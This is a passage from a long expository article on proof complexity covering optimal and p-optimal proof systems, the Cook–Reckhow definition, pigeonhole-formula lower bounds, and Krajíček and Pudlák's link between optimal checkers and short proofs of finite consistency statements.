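# Optimal proof systems and whether any single proof checker can be best

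## What a proof checker is and what would make one the best

Proof complexity is the branch of logic and theoretical computer science that studies how long proofs have to be. Its basic object is the proof checker, a fast mechanical procedure that takes a statement and a candidate proof and either accepts or rejects the pair. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Logicians know many sound checkers, and some allow far shorter proofs than others. A sound checker is optimal if no other sound checker ever allows much shorter proofs, and nobody knows whether an optimal checker exists.

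The question can be stated exactly for propositional logic, whose formulas combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Much practical reasoning can be expressed in such formulas. Beame's course notes *Proof Complexity and Its Applications* mention the claims that a piece of code has no bugs and that no solution to a set of constraints is better than a given value.

### Tautologies and the Cook–Reckhow definition

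A tautology is a propositional formula that is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. For example, "p or not p" is a tautology, but "p or q" is not, because it is false when both variables are false. TAUT is the set of all tautologies, each written as a string of symbols. One falsifying assignment is enough to show that a formula is not in TAUT, but it is harder to show that a formula is in TAUT. The obvious method is a truth table, which goes through all 2^n assignments to n variables, and with a hundred variables no computer could check them all.

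Logic textbooks offer many other methods, with different axioms and rules. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) identified their common feature, that a computer can check a proof in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. They defined a proof system as a polynomial-time function f whose range is exactly TAUT. An input w is a proof, and the output f(w) is the formula that w proves. The system is sound because every output is a tautology, and complete because every tautology is an output and so has at least one proof. For a textbook calculus, f checks each step of w and outputs the last line. If w contains a mistake, f outputs some fixed tautology such as "p or not p", so a faulty proof establishes nothing new.

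People usually think of a checker as something closer to a relation V(A, w), which takes a formula A and a string w and answers yes or no. V must run in polynomial time, and A must be a tautology exactly when V accepts A with some w. The two definitions are equivalent. Given f, let V(A, w) run f on w and accept if the output is A. Given V, let f read a pair (A, w) and output A if V accepts the pair, and a fixed tautology otherwise. The only real difference, as Beame points out, is that under the function definition a proof has to contain the formula it proves.

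Neither version mentions axioms, rules or lines, so the definition covers much more than logical calculi. Truth tables qualify, and so does any correct program for testing whether formulas are satisfiable, with the transcript of its run as the proof. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) gives an algebraic example in which the clause "p or not q or r" becomes the equation (1−p)q(1−r) = 0. Further equations such as p² − p = 0 restrict the variables to 0 and 1, and a derivation of 1 = 0 shows that the original clauses contradict one another. Mathematical theories such as set theory also yield checkers. An optimal checker would have to perform comparably to all of these, and to checkers that nobody has thought of yet. A checker must be sound, but the definition does not require that anyone be able to prove it sound.

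### When every tautology has a short proof

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Beame gives the example of whether 1906001 is composite, for which the equation 1906001 = 1009 × 1889 is a certificate. coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such a certificate. TAUT is in coNP because an assignment that falsifies a formula certifies that it is not a tautology. TAUT is also among the hardest problems in coNP, because a polynomial-time translation turns any coNP problem into the question of whether some formula is a tautology.

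A proof system is polynomially bounded if every tautology A has a proof in it of length at most p(|A|), where p is some fixed polynomial and |A| is the length of A. Cook and Reckhow proved that such a system exists exactly when NP = coNP.

If a polynomially bounded system exists, its proofs are short certificates for tautologies, so TAUT is in NP. Any instance of a coNP problem can be translated into a formula that is a tautology exactly when the answer is "yes". A short proof of the formula certifies the answer, so the problem is in NP too. Hence NP contains all of coNP, and swapping "yes" with "no" gives the reverse inclusion. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then TAUT is in NP, so every tautology has a short certificate, and the procedure that checks these certificates is a polynomially bounded proof system.

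A proof that no polynomially bounded system exists would therefore show that NP and coNP differ. It would also show that P and NP differ, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a problem in P gives another problem in P. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that none of the conventional proof systems is polynomially bounded.

### Simulation and optimality

Optimality is a weaker requirement than having short proofs of every tautology, since an optimal checker may need enormous proofs for some tautologies as long as every other checker does too. To make this precise, say that a system P simulates a system Q if there is a constant c such that every formula with a Q-proof of length m has a P-proof of length at most m^c. P p-simulates Q if a polynomial-time program turns each Q-proof into a P-proof of the same formula. Simulation guarantees only that the P-proof exists, while p-simulation also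 gives an efficient way to find it from the Q-proof. Every p-simulation is a simulation, because a polynomial-time program can only write an output of polynomial length. A system that simulates a polynomially bounded one is itself polynomially bounded.

A system is optimal if it simulates every proof system for TAUT, and p-optimal if it p-simulates every one. The names come from a 1989 paper by Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák, though Krajíček regards the problem as implicit in Cook and Reckhow's notion of simulation. The exponent c may differ from one simulated system to the next, and with c = 2 a proof of a thousand symbols may turn into one of a million, so an engineer might reject an optimal checker as impractical.

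All proof systems for TAUT are sound and complete, so they prove the same formulas and differ only in how long the proofs are. An optimal checker would therefore prove nothing that truth tables cannot. No proof system is sounder than another, because a checker that accepts even one formula that isn't a tautology is not a proof system.

A short proof may exist and still be very hard to find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller showed in 2019 that for resolution, a simple system described below, no algorithm finds proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one unless P = NP. Cook and Reckhow observe that if P did equal NP, a fast algorithm could decide whether a given proposition of set theory has a proof of at most n symbols. A p-optimal checker would only translate proofs that someone had already found in another system.

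There are eight conceivable ways for polynomially bounded, p-optimal and optimal systems to exist or not. Every polynomially bounded system is optimal, and so is every p-optimal one, which removes three of the eight. Krajíček lists the five that remain:

| Polynomially bounded system | p-optimal system | Optimal system | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| exists | exists | exists | One system has short proofs of everything, and a search for proofs in any other system can become a search in this one |
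| exists | none | exists | Every tautology has a short proof in one system, but other systems may still help in finding proofs |
| none | exists | exists | Some tautologies have only long proofs in every system, yet one system is enough for both length and search |
| none | none | exists | One system is enough for questions of length, but search may gain from using several |
| none | none | none | No single system is enough for either purpose |

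Krajíček thinks the last row the most likely. No one has excluded any of the others.

Ruling out a best checker is hard partly because it would separate complexity classes that nobody can yet separate. E contains the problems solvable in time 2^(cn) for some constant c. NE contains those whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in time of this form, and coNE contains the complements of the problems in NE. According to *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026), Krajíček and Pudlák proved that if no optimal system exists then NE ≠ coNE, and that if no p-optimal system exists then E ≠ NE.

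### One family of formulas in several checkers

The pigeonhole principle shows how much the choice of checker can matter. If n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, some hole contains at least two. In propositional logic, the variable p(i, j) means that pigeon i sits in hole j. For each pigeon, one clause (an "or" of variables and negated variables) means that it sits in some hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause means that they do not both sit there. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, so the negation of their conjunction is a tautology.

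With ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which contain 1,210 occurrences of variables in total. In general the formula grows like n³, so it stays small enough to print, but its truth table for n = 10 has 2^110 rows, about 1.3 × 10^33.

Resolution works only with clauses. Its single rule infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". To prove a tautology, one starts from the clauses of its negation and derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. For example, resolution can refute the claim that three pigeons fit into two holes, a and b, with no two sharing a hole. Here 1a means "pigeon 1 sits in hole a". The clauses "2a or 2b" and "not 1a or not 2a" give "not 1a or 2b", and "not 1a or 3b" follows in the same way. Resolving "not 1a or 2b" with "not 2b or not 3b" gives "not 1a or not 3b", and resolving that with "not 1a or 3b" gives "not 1a" in the fourth step.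 Four more steps give "not 1b", and another two, using "1a or 1b", give the empty clause. The refutation takes ten steps, while a truth table for the same clauses has 64 rows.

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution proofs of generalized pigeonhole principles*, obtained an exponential lower bound even for cn pigeons in n holes, for any fixed c greater than 1. These theorems also limit the main family of modern satisfiability solvers, which produces what amounts to resolution proofs. Such a solver needs exponential time on these formulas, however it searches.

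A Frege system is an ordinary textbook proof system for propositional logic. It has a finite set of sound axiom schemes and rules, such as modus ponens, that can derive every logical consequence of any given formulas, and its lines can be arbitrary formulas. If two Frege systems use the same connectives, translating a proof from one to the other lengthens it by at most a constant factor, because each rule of one has a fixed derivation in the other. If they use different connectives, the translation is more complicated, but proof length still grows at most polynomially.

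Cook and Reckhow first tried to prove the principle in a Frege system by induction. Suppose that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes without sharing. Take away the last pigeon and the last hole, and move whichever pigeon was in that hole to the place the last pigeon has left. Now n pigeons sit in n − 1 holes without sharing, and repeating the move leads to two pigeons in one hole, which is absurd. The new arrangement has the formula

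q(i, j) = p(i, j) or (p(i, n) and p(n+1, j)).

The right-hand side uses three old variables, so each round triples the number of variable occurrences in a formula. After the nine rounds needed to go from ten holes to one, a single formula contains 3^9 = 19,683 of them.

Extended Frege avoids the growth by adding a rule to Frege that introduces a new variable as an abbreviation for any formula. Making each q(i, j) a variable keeps the lines short, and Cook and Reckhow obtained a proof of length proportional to n^5 this way. For some years the pigeonhole formulas were the standard evidence that abbreviations can shorten proofs exponentially.

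Buss (1987) removed that evidence with a different argument in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*. Buss counted the holes that the first m pigeons occupy. If no two pigeons share, the count rises with each new pigeon, so n + 1 pigeons would occupy more than the n holes available. The formulas that express this count must not grow too fast. In ordinary addition, a digit may depend on a carry from far to its right, and formulas built this way become slightly too large. Buss instead used carry-save addition, a technique from circuit design that replaces several numbers with two that have the same sum. Each new digit then depends on only a few old ones, so the formulas grow by a constant factor at each of about log n levels and the total size remains polynomial.

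Buss's generous estimate for the size of the whole Frege proof was n^20. Ignoring constant factors, that is larger than the naive expansion of the extended Frege proof, which is about n^4 · 3^n, until n reaches about 60. The result concerns how proof size grows with n, which is all that simulation measures. *Quasipolynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 2015) later showed that even the original inductive argument fits into Frege proofs only slightly longer than polynomial.

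### The ladder of known systems

Beame orders these checkers by what a line of a proof may contain, from the most restricted to the least. In resolution, a line is a clause. In constant-depth Frege, it is a formula in which "and" and "or" alternate only a fixed number of times. AC0[p]-Frege also allows gates that count modulo a prime p. Frege systems allow any formula. Extended Frege in effect allows circuits, which compute an intermediate result once and use it many times.

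A family of tautologies separates two proof systems if it has short proofs in the stronger one but not in the weaker one. Such separations show that neither resolution nor constant-depth Frege, two of the weaker systems, can be optimal. Buss and Turán showed that resolution does not p-simulate constant-depth Frege. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that constant-depth Frege has no polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole formulas, and two teams later improved the lower bound to exponential. Frege systems do have short proofs of these formulas, so constant-depth Frege does not simulate Frege.

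Counting gates held up progress for decades, and *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems* (Krajíček, 2026) describes a search of more than thirty years for lower bounds on proof systems that use them. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, September 2026) settled a simple case, resolution over parities, in which each line is an "or" of equations modulo 2. It shows that a version of the pigeonhole principle with the hole numbers in binary needs proofs of size 2^(Ω(n/log² n)) in this system, which is exponential in roughly the cube root of the formula's length. The proof assistant Lean has checked the result. A Frege system can prove the same formula with a short proof by translating the binary digits back into the variables p(i, j) and applying Buss's counting argument, so resolution over parities is not optimal either.

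A partial result for AC0[p]-Frege itself came the following month. Pang (2026), in *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials*, linked the size of its proofs to the degree of the polynomials in an algebraic refutation of the same formula. If every such refutation needs degree close enough to n/2, where n is the number of variables, then AC0[p]-Frege proofs must be long. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, proved a degree bound of this kind for random formulas, strong enough to rule out polynomial-size proofs whose lines have depth 2. According to Conneryd's disclosure, two of OpenAI's models mainly conceived the proofs. The paper also shows that these random formulas have refutations whose degree is slightly too low for the method to reach depth 3, so lower bounds for deeper lines will need other formulas. Separating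 the depth-2 system from a stronger one would also require short proofs of these random formulas in the stronger system, which the paper does not supply.

No one has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for full Frege systems, and *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) reports that they still resist every known technique. So no one has separated Frege from extended Frege, although Buss called an exponential gap the natural conjecture. Krajíček notes that a Frege system might even be the best checker, in any of the four senses in the first four rows of the table. Few people believe this, but guesses about the stronger systems have been wrong before, as with the pigeonhole formulas. Cook and Reckhow also suspected that adding the substitution rule, which lets a proof pass from a formula to any instance of it in one step, might make a Frege system stronger than extended Frege. Later work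 showed that extended Frege p-simulates the resulting system.

The checkers above extended Frege come from whole mathematical theories, up to set theory and beyond. They seem much stronger, but no one has found a family of tautologies for which any of them provably has proofs more than polynomially shorter than extended Frege's.

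## 1975–1987: What a theory can prove about checkers and about its own consistency

Mathematical theories yield checkers because they can prove that propositional formulas are tautologies. The strength of such a checker depends on which other checkers the theory can prove sound, as Stephen Cook found in 1975. It also depends on how briefly the theory can prove that it has no short contradictions, which Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák studied between 1979 and 1987.

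### Theories of arithmetic and their checkers

A first-order theory of arithmetic has variables for natural numbers, symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". The axioms of Robinson arithmetic state a few basic facts about addition and multiplication and don't include induction, while Peano arithmetic allows induction for every property that its language can express. S^1_2, which Buss introduced in 1986, lies in between. It allows only a short form of induction, and only for NP properties. If A is an NP property, A(0) holds and A(x) always implies A(x+1), then A(|x|) holds for every x, where |x| is the number of binary digits of x. This induction takes only as many steps as the input has digits, so it suits reasoning about polynomial-time computation.

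These theories can also express statements about formulas, proofs and programs, since a number can encode any string of symbols. Each has a formula Taut(x) that means "x is a tautology". If a polynomial-time program accepts a string, even Robinson arithmetic has a polynomial-length proof of this. Pudlák (1998) explains why in *The Lengths of Proofs*. The record of a run is a string of bits, and it is correct if certain small groups of bits fit the program's rules. There are polynomially many groups, and the proof checks them one at a time.

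*Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories* (Krajíček and Pudlák, 1989) defines a checker P(T) for a theory T. A proof of a formula A in P(T) is a proof in T of the sentence Taut(A). The definition in Pudlák's *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) requires only that T is consistent, contains Robinson arithmetic and has axioms that a program can recognize in polynomial time.

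P(T) is then a proof system in the sense of Cook and Reckhow, since a program can check a T-proof line by line in polynomial time. Every tautology has a proof, because T can evaluate the formula under each assignment, although this takes exponentially many steps. P(T) is also sound. If A is not a tautology, some assignment falsifies it, and T proves this by computation, so a proof of Taut(A) would make T inconsistent.

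This argument uses the consistency of T but not the truth of its axioms. For example, one can add to Peano arithmetic the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the resulting theory is still consistent, so its checker never accepts a proof of a formula that isn't a tautology.

The pigeonhole formulas show how P(T) can benefit from general theorems. Peano arithmetic proves by induction that for every n, the pigeonhole formula for n holes is a tautology. A proof of the formula for a particular n takes this fixed proof, substitutes the numeral for n, and adds a computation showing that the given string is the pigeonhole formula for n. The resulting proof has length polynomial in the length of the formula and needs no carry-save addition.

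### The soundness lemma

Let Q be any checker, and let Prf_Q(w, A) be the formula that means "Q accepts w as a proof of A". The soundness statement of Q is the sentence

for all w and A, if Prf_Q(w, A) then Taut(A).

The soundness lemma is that if T proves this sentence, then P(T) p-simulates Q. A program can turn a Q-proof w of a formula A into a P(T)-proof of A as follows.

1. Run Q on w and A, and write down the T-proof that Q accepts them. This is a proof of Prf_Q(w, A), and its length is polynomial in the lengths of w and A.
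2. Write down T's proof of the soundness statement. Its length is a constant, because it does not depend on w or A.
3. Put the particular strings w and A into the soundness statement, which gives "if Prf_Q(w, A) then Taut(A)". The added length is linear in the lengths of w and A.
4. Apply modus ponens to obtain Taut(A).

The result is a T-proof of Taut(A), which is a P(T)-proof of A, and the program took polynomial time to write it.

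The lemma implies that adding Q's soundness statement to a theory as an axiom gives a theory whose checker p-simulates Q. Every checker has a soundness statement, so for every checker there is a theory whose checker p-simulates it. However, one may have no proof of the added axiom.

The lemma also implies that if P(T) does not p-simulate Q, then T cannot prove that Q is sound. For example, let T be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can formalize nearly all their proofs. If P(ZFC) does not p-simulate a checker, then ZFC cannot prove that the checker is sound, so ordinary mathematics could not establish that it is trustworthy. Rewriting the checker's program would not help. A theory may prove soundness for one program and not for another that accepts the same proofs, but if T proved it for even one such program, the four steps would give a p-simulation.

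The converse of the lemma is false, because P(T) trivially p-simulates itself but T cannot prove that P(T) is sound. A contradiction in T would give P(T) a proof of "p and not p", which is not a tautology. If T proved P(T) sound, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So Q can surpass P(T) only if T cannot prove Q sound, but this condition is not sufficient.

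### What S^1_2 proves sound

Cook's original result concerned PV, a theory of equations between polynomial-time functions that is much weaker than ZFC. Buss later showed that S^1_2 is a conservative extension of PV for the statements that matter here, meaning that it proves no new ones. Krajíček and Pudlák state the combined theorem for S^1_2 and extended resolution, which adds abbreviations to resolution and has the same power as extended Frege. S^1_2 proves that extended resolution is sound, and extended resolution p-simulates every checker that S^1_2 proves sound.

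The soundness lemma alone would give a p-simulation by P(S^1_2), which appears to be far stronger than extended resolution. A p-simulation by extended resolution also requires a translation from arithmetic into propositional logic. Suppose S^1_2 proves that every string x has a certain property decidable in polynomial time. For each n, a propositional formula expresses that all strings of length n have the property, using variables for the bits of x and for the steps of the computation. Translating the S^1_2-proof line by line gives polynomially long extended Frege proofs of these formulas. Krajíček (2003) carries this out for a closely related theory in *Proof complexity and arithmetic*. An induction up to n becomes a chain of n implications, and where the arithmetical proof asserts that an object exists, the propositional proof introduces abbreviations for its bits.

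Now let the property be the soundness of Q. The translated formula means "if x is a Q-proof of y, then the assignment z satisfies y", with variables for the bits of x, y and z. If w is a Q-proof of A, substituting the bits of w and A for x and y makes the condition "w is a Q-proof of A" true. Extended Frege can prove this condition by evaluating it, and so derive "z satisfies A". A further short derivation gives A itself.

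The other half of the theorem requires S^1_2 to prove that extended resolution is sound. The natural argument goes through a proof line by line, showing by induction that for any values of the original variables, the abbreviations can be given values that make all the lines so far true. The existence of such values is an NP property, so S^1_2 has exactly the induction that this argument needs.

Extended resolution is therefore the best checker among those whose soundness S^1_2 can prove. Any better checker would need stronger principles to prove its soundness.

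In 1985 Martin Dowd used the theorem to answer the question Cook and Reckhow had left open about the substitution rule. It is enough to show that S^1_2 proves Frege with substitution sound, which is easy. Suppose A is a tautology and B comes from A by substituting formulas for variables. Any assignment to the variables of B gives each of these formulas a truth value. Assigning those values to the variables of A makes A true, and B has the same value, so B is also a tautology. By induction on the number of lines, every line of a proof with substitution is a tautology. The Cook–Buss theorem then gives a program that turns such proofs into extended Frege proofs.

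A direct translation is harder to find. A substitution step can be replaced by repeating the whole proof up to that point with the new formulas in it, but many such steps in succession can make the proof exponentially long. Krajíček and Pudlák found an explicit translation that avoids this repetition by giving each line of the proof its own copy of the variables. They defined these copies with abbreviations, working backwards from the end of the proof, so that if some line were the first false one, the earlier lines would be exactly the instances from which it follows. Therefore no line can be the first false one, and extended Frege can prove this with short steps.

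Frege with substitution and extended Frege are equivalent in proof length but not in number of lines. Pudlák's example is the formula "p or not p" with 2^n negation signs in front of it. Frege with substitution proves it in a number of lines proportional to n, because a single substitution doubles the number of negations, while extended Frege needs a number proportional to 2^n. The formula itself has more than 2^n symbols, so the two systems still differ only polynomially in total length.

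### Finite consistency statements

The soundness of P(T) amounts to the consistency of T, which T cannot prove. But any proof given to a checker has a definite length, so one can consider a weaker statement that covers only proofs up to a given length. For a theory S and a number n, let Con_S(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of length at most n ends in a contradiction", where length means the number of symbols. With n written in binary, this sentence has only about log n symbols.

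If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's second theorem implies that T cannot prove "for all n, Con_T(n)". But T can prove each individual sentence Con_T(1), Con_T(2) and so on. Each is a true statement about finitely many strings, and T can examine them all, so the only question is how long the proofs must be.

A proof that examines every string of length at most n is very long. With two symbols in the alphabet there are 2^(n+1) − 1 such strings, including the empty one. For n = 100 this is about 2.5 × 10^30, and the proof must contain a separate verification that each string is not a proof of a contradiction. In general, this trivial proof has length 2^(O(n)), that is, at most 2^(cn) for some constant c. The only obvious lower bound on the length of any proof of the sentence is log n, since the proof has to contain the sentence.

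Friedman showed in an unpublished 1979 manuscript that T's proofs of Con_T(n) have length at least proportional to n^(1/4). Pudlák published a general version in 1986, proving that if T is consistent, contains Robinson arithmetic and has an NP set of axioms, then these proofs have length at least n^ε for some ε > 0 that depends on T.

The proof is a finite version of Gödel's argument. Self-reference provides a formula D(n) that T proves equivalent to "D(n) has no T-proof of length at most n". Suppose T had such a proof. Checking that proof inside T would take f(n) symbols, for some polynomial f, and would refute D(n). T would then have a contradiction of length at most c·f(n) for some constant c. Since T is consistent, every proof of D(n) is longer than n.

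This reasoning can also be carried out in T, so T proves that Con_T(c·f(n)) implies D(n). For a particular n, this proof takes only a power of log n symbols, so any proof of Con_T(c·f(n)) gives a proof of D(n) that is hardly longer. Since D(n) has no proof of length n or less, Con_T(c·f(n)) needs a proof of length at least about n. If f(n) is n^k, then Con_T(m) needs a proof of length at least about m^(1/k).

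The exponent thus depends on how briefly T can verify its own proofs. In 1987, Pudlák shortened these verifications and raised the lower bound to a constant times n/(log n)². His result is for first-order logic with an added rule, due to Rosser, that lets a proof name an object once it has shown that the object exists. The rule seems to shorten some proofs, but Pudlák notes that no one can prove that it does.

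### Short proofs by partial truth definitions

Pudlák proved in 1986 that T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), although the trivial proofs are exponentially long. The theorem covers finitely axiomatized theories that can encode finite sequences of their own objects, and also Peano arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which have infinitely many axioms.

The natural way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that "0 = 1" is not true. T cannot do this in general, because Tarski proved that no formula of T defines truth for all sentences of T. But a proof of length at most n contains only formulas whose connectives and quantifiers are nested at most n deep, and a formula of T can define truth for these. Truth for formulas of depth k + 1 is defined from truth for formulas of depth k.

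If each definition repeated the previous one several times, the definitions would grow exponentially in length, as the formulas did in the inductive proof of the pigeonhole principle. Rewriting each definition to contain the previous one only once avoids this. The truth definition for depth n then has polynomial length, and so do T's proofs that it handles "and", "not", "for all" and the other logical symbols correctly.

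With this definition, T proves in polynomial length that its axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth. Let I(x) mean that every line is true in every T-proof that has length at most x and formulas of depth at most n. T proves I(0) and "I(x) implies I(x+1)", and then derives I(1), I(2) and so on up to I(n). Since T also proves that "0 = 1" is not true, it proves Con_T(n), the statement that no T-proof of length at most n ends with "0 = 1".

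Gödel's theorem still holds, because each n needs its own truth definition. The proofs follow a common pattern, and a program can generate them in polynomial time, but T has no single proof that covers all n.

Pudlák reports a sharper bound for the finitely axiomatized theories, where the proof's length is at most proportional to n. One can rearrange a length-n proof of a contradiction so that its formulas have depth at most about √n, and a truth definition for depth d takes about d² symbols, or about n symbols here. T can also reach I(n) much faster than one step at a time. For logic with Rosser's rule, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of about (log n)². Ignoring constant factors, T's shortest proof that no contradiction can be derived in up to a million symbols is between about 2,500 and a million symbols long, while the trivial proof would have to examine more than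 2^1,000,000 strings.

The constants matter for any practical use. In *Goedel's Second*, a message to a logic mailing list, Friedman recalls that the 1979 manuscript was meant to give definite numbers for formal systems close to actual mathematical practice. He describes the state of that project as rather unclear.

### From consistency proofs back to checkers

These bounds show that a new axiom can make proofs much shorter. Let Con(T) be the full consistency statement "for all n, Con_T(n)". T + Con(T) proves Con_T(n) in about log n symbols, by substituting the numeral for n into the new axiom, while the shortest proof in T has at least n^ε symbols. The gap is even larger between Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and Gödel–Bernays set theory, which adds classes but proves no new theorems about sets. Let t(n) be a tower of n twos, so that t(4) is 65,536 and t(5) is 2^65,536. Pudlák shows that Gödel–Bernays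 theory proves the consistency of Zermelo–Fraenkel theory up to length t(n) with a proof of length polynomial in n, while the shortest proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel theory has at least t(n)^ε symbols.

The gap is so large only because the arithmetical sentence is so short. A propositional formula that expresses Con_T(n) needs variables for every symbol of a possible contradiction, so it has at least n symbols rather than log n. P(T) proves this formula in length polynomial in n, and no other checker can improve on that more than polynomially. The gap therefore does not show that the stronger theory has a better propositional checker.

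The short consistency proofs make P(T) stronger than the soundness lemma suggests. Suppose T cannot prove that Q is sound, but T + Con(T) can. Pudlák, building on a lemma of Krajíček, shows that P(T) still p-simulates Q, at least when T is S^1_2 plus a true axiom of the form "every number has a certain property that one can check by a bounded search". A theorem of Rohit Parikh implies that, for some polynomial p, the soundness of Q for proofs of length m follows in T from Con_T(p(m)). T has a polynomially long proof of Con_T(p(m)), so it can prove Q sound for proofs of length m, and the rest of the argument is the same as before. A checker can therefore surpass P(T) only if even T + Con(T) cannot prove it sound.

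This also explains why P(S^1_2) seems much stronger than extended Frege. Extended Frege p-simulates the checkers that S^1_2 proves sound, while P(S^1_2) p-simulates those that S^1_2 + Con(S^1_2) proves sound. It is unknown whether P(S^1_2) is strictly stronger than extended Frege.

### Consistency of a stronger theory

If T proves S consistent, T's proofs of Con_S(n) have length about log n, and if S is T itself, Pudlák's bounds apply. The remaining question is how long these proofs are when S is stronger than T, for example when S consists of T and a further axiom that T cannot prove. The method of partial truth definitions then fails, because T would have to show that the axioms of S are true, and for the further axiom this would amount to proving it. Krajíček remarks that when T is a weak arithmetic and S is ZFC, T seems to have no way to prove Con_S(n) except to list all the S-proofs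 of length at most n, which takes 2^(O(n)) symbols.

Pudlák conjectured in 1986 that T has no polynomially long proofs of Con_S(n) when S is T + Con(T). A partial result in Pudlák's later paper supports the conjecture. For any sequence of T-proofs of these sentences, S cannot prove, for all n at once, that the nth member is a proof of Con_S(n). If it could, S could also prove its own full consistency, contradicting Gödel's theorem. But short T-proofs might exist even if S cannot prove that the whole sequence is correct, so the conjecture remains open.

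For some stronger theories the proofs are short. *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, another message to the mailing list, describes how Pavel Hrubeš used a specially designed self-referential sentence to construct a theory T that has polynomially long proofs of Con_S(n) for a proper extension S of T. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a more natural example, in which T is Peano arithmetic and S adds a weakened consistency statement that Peano arithmetic still cannot prove. So a conjecture that every proper extension requires long proofs would be false, and the strength of the added axiom matters.

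It would be a major result to prove, for some particular T and S, that T has only long proofs of Con_S(n), the statement that S has no contradiction of length at most n. Krajíček points out that this would show that T does not prove NP = coNP. If T did prove NP = coNP, Con_S(n) would be equivalent in T to the existence of a short certificate, and T could prove Con_S(n) by verifying that certificate. In 1989 Krajíček and Pudlák showed that an optimal checker exists exactly when a single theory T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent S.

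## 1989: A best checker exists exactly when one theory has short proofs of every other's finite consistency

The equivalence replaces a question about every possible checker with one about a single theory and the length of its proofs. Krajíček and Pudlák proved it as part of a theorem about nine statements. Statements (1) to (5) are all equivalent and concern only how long proofs have to be. Statements (6) to (9) also require that a program can find the proofs.

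### The five statements

The notation T ⊢[k] F means that the theory T has a proof of F with at most k symbols, and s_P(A) is the length of the shortest P-proof of the formula A. The letter p always stands for a polynomial.

(1) Some theory T with finitely many axioms, all true of the natural numbers, has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements of every consistent theory S with finitely many axioms.

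∃T ∀S ∃p ∀n: T ⊢[p(n)] Con_S(n)

(2) An optimal checker exists.

∃P ∀Q ∃p ∀A ∈ TAUT: s_P(A) ≤ p(s_Q(A))

(3) Some checker has short proofs of all the formulas in any NP set of tautologies.

∃P ∀X ⊆ TAUT with X ∈ NP ∃p ∀A ∈ X: s_P(A) ≤ p(|A|)

(4) Some checker has short proofs of all the formulas in any set of tautologies that is sparse and in P. A set is sparse if the number of its members of length at most n is bounded by a polynomial in n.

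∃P ∀X ⊆ TAUT with X ∈ P and X sparse ∃p ∀A ∈ X: s_P(A) ≤ p(|A|)

(5) Every coNP set L has a nondeterministic machine M (one that may guess) that accepts exactly the members of L and is fast on every sparse subset of L that is in P.

∀L ∈ coNP ∃M ∀X ⊆ L with X ∈ P and X sparse ∃p ∀w ∈ X: M accepts w within p(|w|) steps

In each statement the polynomial comes after "for every S", "for every Q" or "for every X", so it may be different for each S, Q or X. A later result of Joost Joosten shows how much this order matters.

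Krajíček and Pudlák point out that the theory T need not be true, as long as it is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic. The version in Krajíček's lecture notes also allows T to have infinitely many axioms if a program can recognize them in polynomial time, so it covers Peano arithmetic and ZFC.

### Two constructions

The proof needs three constructions to get from checkers to theories and back. The first is the checker P(T) of a theory T, in which a proof of A is a T-proof of Taut(A).

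One of them turns a checker P into a theory S(P) by adding the statement that P is sound to a weak base theory such as S^1_2. The added axiom is true because P is sound. As in the soundness lemma, whenever P has a proof w of A, S(P) has a proof of Taut(A) of length polynomial in the lengths of w and A.

For familiar checkers such as Frege with substitution, the axiom adds nothing, because S^1_2 already proves it. It matters only for a checker whose soundness is hard to prove.

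The other construction turns the sentence Con_S(n) into a propositional formula τ_S(n). A program can tell in polynomial time whether a given string is an S-proof of a contradiction. For strings of length at most n, a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates can do the same job, and the number of gates is polynomial in n. Let the circuit output "true" when the string is not a proof of a contradiction. Now give each bit of the string a variable, and give each gate a variable too. If a gate g computes "x and y", write down the condition "g if and only if (x and y)", and do the same for the other gates. The formula τ_S(n) is

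if all the gate conditions hold, then the output variable is true.

If S has no contradiction of length at most n, every assignment that satisfies the gate conditions makes the output true, so τ_S(n) is a tautology. If S has such a contradiction, its bits and the resulting gate values falsify τ_S(n).

A check that takes n^l steps needs at most n^(2l) gates, ignoring constant factors. For n = 100 and l = 2, that is 10^8 gates, far fewer than the 2.5 × 10^30 strings of length at most 100.

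The proof also requires short derivations of Con_S(n) from Taut(τ_S(n)). In 1989 Krajíček and Pudlák added to the base theory a true axiom stating that the translation is correct. More recent versions of the proof carry out the verification in S^1_2.

### From an optimal checker to the theory

Suppose P is an optimal checker. The theory that statement (1) asks for is S(P). To see this, let S be any consistent theory.

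1. The formulas τ_S(1), τ_S(2) and so on are tautologies, because S is consistent. A program can recognize them in polynomial time, by generating the members of the sequence up to the length of the given formula and comparing.
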